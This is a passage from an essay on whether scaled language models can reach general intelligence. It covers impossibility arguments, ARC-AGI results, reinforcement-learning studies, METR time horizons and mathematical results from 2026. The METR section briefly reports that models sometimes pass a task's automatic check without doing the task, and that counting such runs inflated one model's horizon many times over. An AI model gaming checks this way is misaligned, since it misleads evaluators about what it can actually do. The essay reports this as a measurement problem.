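The positive result also assumes a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Writing a million tokens to answer a 1,000-token question also takes a lot of computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that very long chains are probably impractical for large models. But the argument applies only to models that answer immediately, and developers now train their best models to reason at length. The argument explains why developers had to do this, but gives little reason to think their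 progress will stall.

### Whether human-like thinking is too hard to learn

A more ambitious claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who say they have proved that no practical method can learn human-like cognition from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies

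Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, and ε(n) is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 20 of them, random guessing would be right 2% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. She is also allowed to fail most of the time.

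The proof works by contradiction. It uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which you get samples of labelled data and a promise that either some small program labels everything correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Earlier work showed that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the time required quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could run it several times on the samples and test the best program it found on fresh ones. If that program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so a fast method can't exist. Van Rooij's team concludes that any AI produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however human it seems.

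Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof defines data too broadly. It requires a learning method to work on any data a fast program could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and a highly structured one. Someone playing chess, for instance, follows the rules of chess. The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some data, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is among the data that defeat them.

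Guerzhoy adds that the mathematics would be the same if you replaced "human-like behaviour" in the proof with sorting photographs into categories, or even with telling bright images from dark ones. Neural networks have sorted photographs well since 2012.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no method suits that behaviour the way some network designs suit images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that this is impossible, or that anyone has proved human behaviour learnable.

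Some evidence also suggests that human writing isn't the worst case. By the formula in the previous section, Chinchilla gave the right token a typical probability of about 14%, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that predicting a token is a simple situation and that models fail badly in complex ones, but that claim about how models behave needs testing. Even a valid proof would be about imitating people, whereas AGI only has to do their work at least as well.

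### Compounding errors

In a March 2023 talk, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, each based on the ones before.) His argument assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, independent of earlier steps, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. If the probability of getting one step right is p, the probability of getting t steps right is p^t. This falls exponentially as t grows, so under these assumptions the model would almost certainly fail at long enough tasks.

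The arithmetic is correct. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for task length. If accuracy per step is p, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds of success | Steps at 90% odds of success |
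|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times longer, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. The formula LeCun used to argue against language models therefore also explains how measured time horizons could grow exponentially while scores on short tasks barely moved.

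Sinha's team also tested the assumptions. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time, but even for the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy on the first turn was higher, so it must have got worse over the run.

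To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, and larger models had the same weakness. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, which is worse than LeCun assumed. But when the researchers corrected the whole record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100.

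Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more additions in one go. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Among 2025 models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, at a success rate of at least 80%. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy would be about 99.99% per addition.

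Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models may have escaped their mistakes by ignoring them rather than repairing them. Telling models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. The test also counts a run as failed after any mistake, so it gives no credit for a later correction.

Correcting errors could greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. A model that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. If it fixes 99 out of 100, the task can be 6,931 steps long. A programmer who runs tests after every change works in much the same way. Correction helps much less when errors are hard to notice or impossible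 to undo, such as a bad argument in a legal brief or a payment to the wrong account. LeCun's argument therefore still has some merit for such tasks, but it is not a general reason to think language models are doomed.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers can only run mathematical models, they say, and human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. In their view, nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system, so more computing power won't help.

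Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 would have about $13,000 on average, but the typical player would have 52 cents. Landgrebe and Smith say that life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way. If so, the past is an unreliable sample of the future, and a model that does well on its training data is not guaranteed to do well on what comes next.

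They are right that there is no guarantee. They also rightly reject a popular argument for the other side, which relies on the theorem that a big enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but it does not show whether training can find them.

But "no guarantee" does not imply "impossible". A few lines of code can model the gamble perfectly, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, so their argument depends mainly on their claim that nobody can model those systems. AIXI's optimality does not require ergodicity either, as Genewein and colleagues note, though AIXI is not usable as a practical design.

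The bigger problem is that an AGI doesn't have to be a model of a human being. Landgrebe and Smith say people respond well to new situations without preparation. People evidently do this without a complete model of the world, so it's unclear why a machine would need one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole organism, and point out that intoxication or illness in one part of the brain impairs such behaviour. This shows human brains are fragile, but not that every other design must fail.

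Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Researchers can test this prediction, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games already count somewhat against it. Landgrebe and Smith also document flaws in popular benchmarks at length, but concede that these flaws can't prove that machines lack general intelligence.

### What proofs can settle

Any proof that AGI is impossible has to explain why the same obstacle doesn't rule out human intelligence. If the brain works by computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, the limits of computation apply to people too. Nobody can quickly find the perfect solution to every large scheduling problem, but airlines run on schedules that are good enough. Complexity theory mostly describes the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing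 power. A convincing proof would have to identify work that skilled people do but that a certain kind of machine cannot.

A proof that scaling cannot produce artificial general intelligence would have to describe the system correctly. Theorems about what models cannot do apply to a precisely defined system, such as a transformer that answers without intermediate steps, and developers can avoid the proven limit by changing the system. For example, a model that cannot internally track five cups as they are swapped can write down their positions after each swap, or write and run a short program. Few proofs cover a model together with its notes, its tools and the tests it runs on its own work.

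Proofs are more useful for narrower questions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes work on the minimum number of written steps that particular problems require. Multiplying that minimum by the price of a token gives the lowest possible cost of solving the problem in written steps. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether training produces a model that can solve the problem, or one that copes with novelty and keeps learning after release.

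## Laboratory tests for missing abilities

Researchers can't prove what a trained model will be able to do, so they have designed tests for the abilities that sceptics think scaling cannot supply. Models have passed some of these tests and failed others. A pass that took only a bigger training run supports even the narrow reading of the scaling hypothesis, while a pass that needed a new method supports only the broad one. If the developer trained the model on very similar tests, the pass may be weak evidence for either reading.

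### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so he wanted problems that nobody could prepare for. In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, you see a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape, or to move shapes as if gravity pulled them. You then have to apply the rule to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

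For five years, bigger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. Base models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, so beating the test took a new method, not just larger pretraining runs. In a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet calls ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of the ability to handle new situations.

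ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. eWeek reported that at launch DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3% and Claude 3.7 scored zero. Reasoning models have since become good at these puzzles too, but the foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the improvement. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. While working on a puzzle written as plain numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. That is the standard colour code for ARC-AGI, but the testers had not told the model the code or the name of the test.

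Targeted training can achieve a lot even without scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that the IT company trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training and generating answers together took a little over four hours on one chip. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reached 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without any neural network. A high score is therefore evidence of general intelligence only if the system's developers did not prepare it for the test.

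ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, the set of games described earlier, to make preparation harder. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the goal. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games unlike the 25 public ones.

It also scored efficiency, because a player can complete many levels of such games through patient exploration. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that kept a map of which actions led to which screens. On an early preview, the program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels without any training, far more than the language models of the time.

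In the final version, the score for a level is roughly

(actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more toward the total. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 62.7%, so a total of 62.7% does not mean that a model finished that share of the games.

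ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra's more famous score of 99.9% is not comparable with these because it comes from a different harness.

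### The harness dispute

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

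ARC Prize then tested Astra in both harnesses. In the one that preserves reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. Evidently, Astra could work out nearly all the games, and most of its shortfall in the standard harness came from losing access to its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize still defends the standard harness, because it tests every company's model in the same way and because a future AGI should be able to cope with it. 62.7% is clearly the right number for measuring progress since March. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But 99.9% seems more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human testers also kept their thoughts between moves.

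Scores achieved with a harness can be misleading if its designers build their own problem-solving into it. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's harness is less open to this objection because it relies on general features that OpenAI offers to any developer, not on strategies for particular games.

### What Chollet and ARC Prize conclude

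ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and concedes that it was wrong to predict, before the launch, that AI systems would need much more trial and error than people even in games they could solve. In the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, on average. Even so, Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Astra is also less cost-efficient than people. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers earned about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

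Chollet has long criticised the focus on language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes his old remark that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, made the narrower claim that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Astra doesn't refute that claim, since its developers added a great deal to pretraining. But the older remark looks much weaker now that a system built around a language model has almost completed Chollet's hardest test.

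Outsiders don't know how much of the rise came from OpenAI's larger training run, better methods or practice on similar games. Keeping the test games hidden prevents memorisation, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of its own games of the same kind. In a February 2026 post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Chollet expected models to saturate the test in about a year, or faster if the big companies targeted it, and it took about seven months. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump either, and The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

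Games not designed as AI tests offer some evidence of broader ability. OpenAI cites a demonstration by the business professor Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in the commercial game Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but one win is weak evidence. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next, and such a test would be harder to train for because it would have no fixed goal to practise.

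### Reasoning that collapses with difficulty

Another complaint is that reasoning models only appear to reason, and fail once problems get hard enough. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked every move the models wrote.

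On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

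Alex Lawsen's comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* correctly pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple counted them as failures. Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write down their moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 330,000 tokens, far above Apple's limit of 64,000. But a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size.

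Compounding errors better explain much of the collapse. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution if each move carries the same small risk of a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | At 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero | practically zero |

A model that got each move right 99% of the time would appear to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between seven and ten disks, though its reasoning hadn't changed. But compounding errors can't explain everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in the river puzzle. Apple's researchers suspected that the river puzzle was rarer in its training data. If so, the model depended on familiarity more than a general reasoner should.

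Apple's results cover models from early 2025. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, asked it for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the success came from a new method and much human help. It shows that a language model can complete a very long sequence of steps with such help, but not that it could have organised the work itself.

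### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Sceptics also doubt that accurate predictions require an understanding of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. The transformer became extremely good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its answers.

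Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula the researchers recovered was nonsense, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different nonsensical formula. The transformer had apparently learned many local tricks for extending an orbit. General language models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to apply the right law when given examples of orbits and forces, although such models can easily recite it.

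This is direct evidence that compression doesn't automatically lead to the true rule, but it comes from a small model trained only on orbits. An orbit can be extended by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did before Newton, so the training did little to favor representing forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues got a better result with fairly modest changes in method. When they had the model predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a long stretch of the path, and it developed internal representations of the force. The researchers already knew the answer when they chose these changes.

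In its notes on the ARC games, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects, their coordinates and the effects of each control, and used it to plan sequences of moves. In one game it recorded where the player was, which way the player faced and what the player was carrying. These notes were explicit models of small worlds, and they worked. But the games have fixed rules and no hidden randomness, so Astra's success doesn't show that it could form a good model of an economy or a hospital.

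### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only draws out what a base model can already do, scaling it up will eventually stop helping. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

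Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue's team repeatedly found that trained models did better with a few attempts, but base models overtook them with many. On one set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since many mathematics problems have short answers. But the researchers read some of the solutions and found correct reasoning, and the pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely works.

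Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the original, or even did worse, when both had many attempts, as Yue's team would have expected.

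The two results are compatible. Short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable, and longer training on varied tasks can take it further. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that an ability is absent, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256. In practice, raising a success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten is as good as adding an ability, especially when nobody can check a thousand answers. The ProRL result is more relevant to scaling because companies now train for much longer than Yue's team did. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Astra because OpenAI does not release its base model.

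### Learning after release and from few examples

People keep learning on the job, but a model with frozen parameters can't keep what it learns in a session after the session ends. Updating the parameters after release is possible but hard to do well. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a small model write its own study notes on a passage, then trained it on them. They used RL to favour notes that led to better answers later. After training on its notes, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and avoiding it probably requires a new method, since adding more data of the same kind doesn't address it.

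Models can also struggle with new material given to them in the prompt. For *CL-bench*, published in February 2026, researchers at Tencent and Fudan University wrote 500 long documents containing information that models could not have seen in training, such as the rules of invented systems. The ten models they tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Those models are about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what Astra could do. The test also doesn't measure whether a model remembers the material a week later, which is closer to what an employer would want from a new employee.

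Few-shot learning is a separate problem. Transformer compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 supervised hours of driving before the test, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager has driven 1,500 miles, or less than a hundred-thousandth as much. (The teenager has also spent 16 years learning to see and move.)

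LeCun makes a similar point about text in an interview quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. He says a typical language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. But he also says that through sight and touch, a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than the largest model. If that is right, children may need as much data as language models but get a different kind, and developers could give models more of that kind.

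The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best recent measurement of learning from little experience. Astra did better than the human baseline, but only after a vast amount of training. Whether that matters depends on how general the resulting ability is. If Astra can learn any new job from a few examples, the amount of training matters mostly because of its cost. But if it can learn only games and programs, developers will have to pay for more training in every new field.

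### Designs proposed instead

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, and a comparable video model would predict every pixel. JEPA instead compresses its input into an abstract description and then predicts only how that description will change. In a video of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict the position of each leaf, but anyone can predict that the tree will still be standing. A system that doesn't have to predict the leaves can use its capacity for what matters for action.

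Meta tested the idea in V-JEPA 2 (2025). Its researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. They gave a robot a picture of the goal. The model predicted the results of many possible movements, and the robot made the one that the model predicted would bring it closest to the goal. The robot succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up and place objects it had never seen, in new surroundings.

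That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple. LeCun hopes that such models will plan abstract work, such as launching a product, in the same way. There is little evidence for that yet, whereas language models already do a lot of abstract work. V-JEPA 2 also relied on a large amount of passive video, so it is closer to a proposal to scale something other than language models than to a rejection of scaling.

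Belova and colleagues propose replacing the single general model with many small ones, each trained on carefully organised knowledge of one field, and a coordinating model that passes questions to the right ones. Questions about a new drug might go to one model for biochemistry and another for law. Cognizant's puzzle solver shows how well a small specialised model can perform when its designers know the problem in advance. An unfamiliar problem would have no specialised model, so some part of the system would still have to be general enough to create one.

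## Benchmark records and solved research problems

Researchers design most laboratory tests to probe a single suspected weakness, so forecasters usually judge how fast models are improving overall by two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. In 2026 models also solved, or helped to solve, famous problems in mathematics. Nearly all of this success came on tasks with checkable answers, and people disagree about how far it carries over to other work.

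### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for a while. At first every model scores near zero, and a year or two later the best ones score near 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark from a large table of results. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here, s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.2, a model ten points stronger should score 88%, and a model ten points weaker should score 12%. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test if enough other models took both. The zero and the unit are arbitrary (Epoch set GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between scores are meaningful.

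The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by 24.7 points in the next 21 months, up to GPT-6 Astra.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has a more tangible unit. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task. A model then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

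1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but it reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures give a k of about 0.6. The resulting curve predicts that the model has a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task and a 3.5% chance of failing a one-minute task.

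Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person does in that time. METR compares models with people new to the project, such as freelancers, rather than with employees who know the code. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

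The table shows the two measures side by side. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | Epoch index | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
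| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a working week |

The latest horizons are much less certain than the early ones. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few to set an upper bound on the estimate. METR therefore warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The figure for Mythos Preview is right at that threshold, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported it with METR's caution.

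Cheating makes the problem worse, because models sometimes pass a task's automatic check without doing the task, and METR's reviewers have to decide how to score such runs. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating was scored strictly and over 270 hours when it was scored leniently.

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 85% of two-hour tasks and 41% of 16-hour tasks. A curve fitted to these rates crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If counting runs in which the model cheated as successes raises its success rate on 16-hour tasks to 73%, the curve crosses 50% at about 260 hours, 16 times the length of the longest task.

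In November METR published a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the new results put Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and predicted that the tenfold pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If the new figures are right, the slowdown had not begun by November. But the newest part of the trend depends partly on people's estimates of how long the longest tasks would take a human.

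In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis on the earlier data, accounting for errors in the human times. If the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At a doubling time of four months, even an error of 2.3 shifts the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months. A bias that grows with task length would distort the trend more, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

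In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks METR's time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely punish a mistake and rarely require using a scarce resource sparingly. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR. These are good reasons not to treat a horizon as a measure of employability, but they don't explain why it has grown so steadily on the same kind of task. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

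### How long hard tests last

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, many of which take experts hours or days. Epoch AI added the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after adding it.

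The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't account for the rise. Even if the 2025 model would have answered another 42% of Tier 4 correctly without them, its score would have been about 47%.

Scores on older tests also rose, but more slowly. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% that year. Open research problems are a better test in one respect, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved.

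### Mathematics in autumn 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model has solved.

In September OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In OpenAI's version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day, and a public dispute over credit followed.

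On 6 October OpenAI published a batch of papers written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while other reports gave 722 manuscripts. Many of the papers had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the papers without Lean proofs might contain errors.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) illustrates why this matters with a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. A proof limits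 how large such errors can get among numbers too large to check.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts solutions by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Checking the repetition requires derivatives, and there is no workable equivalent of a derivative for whole numbers.

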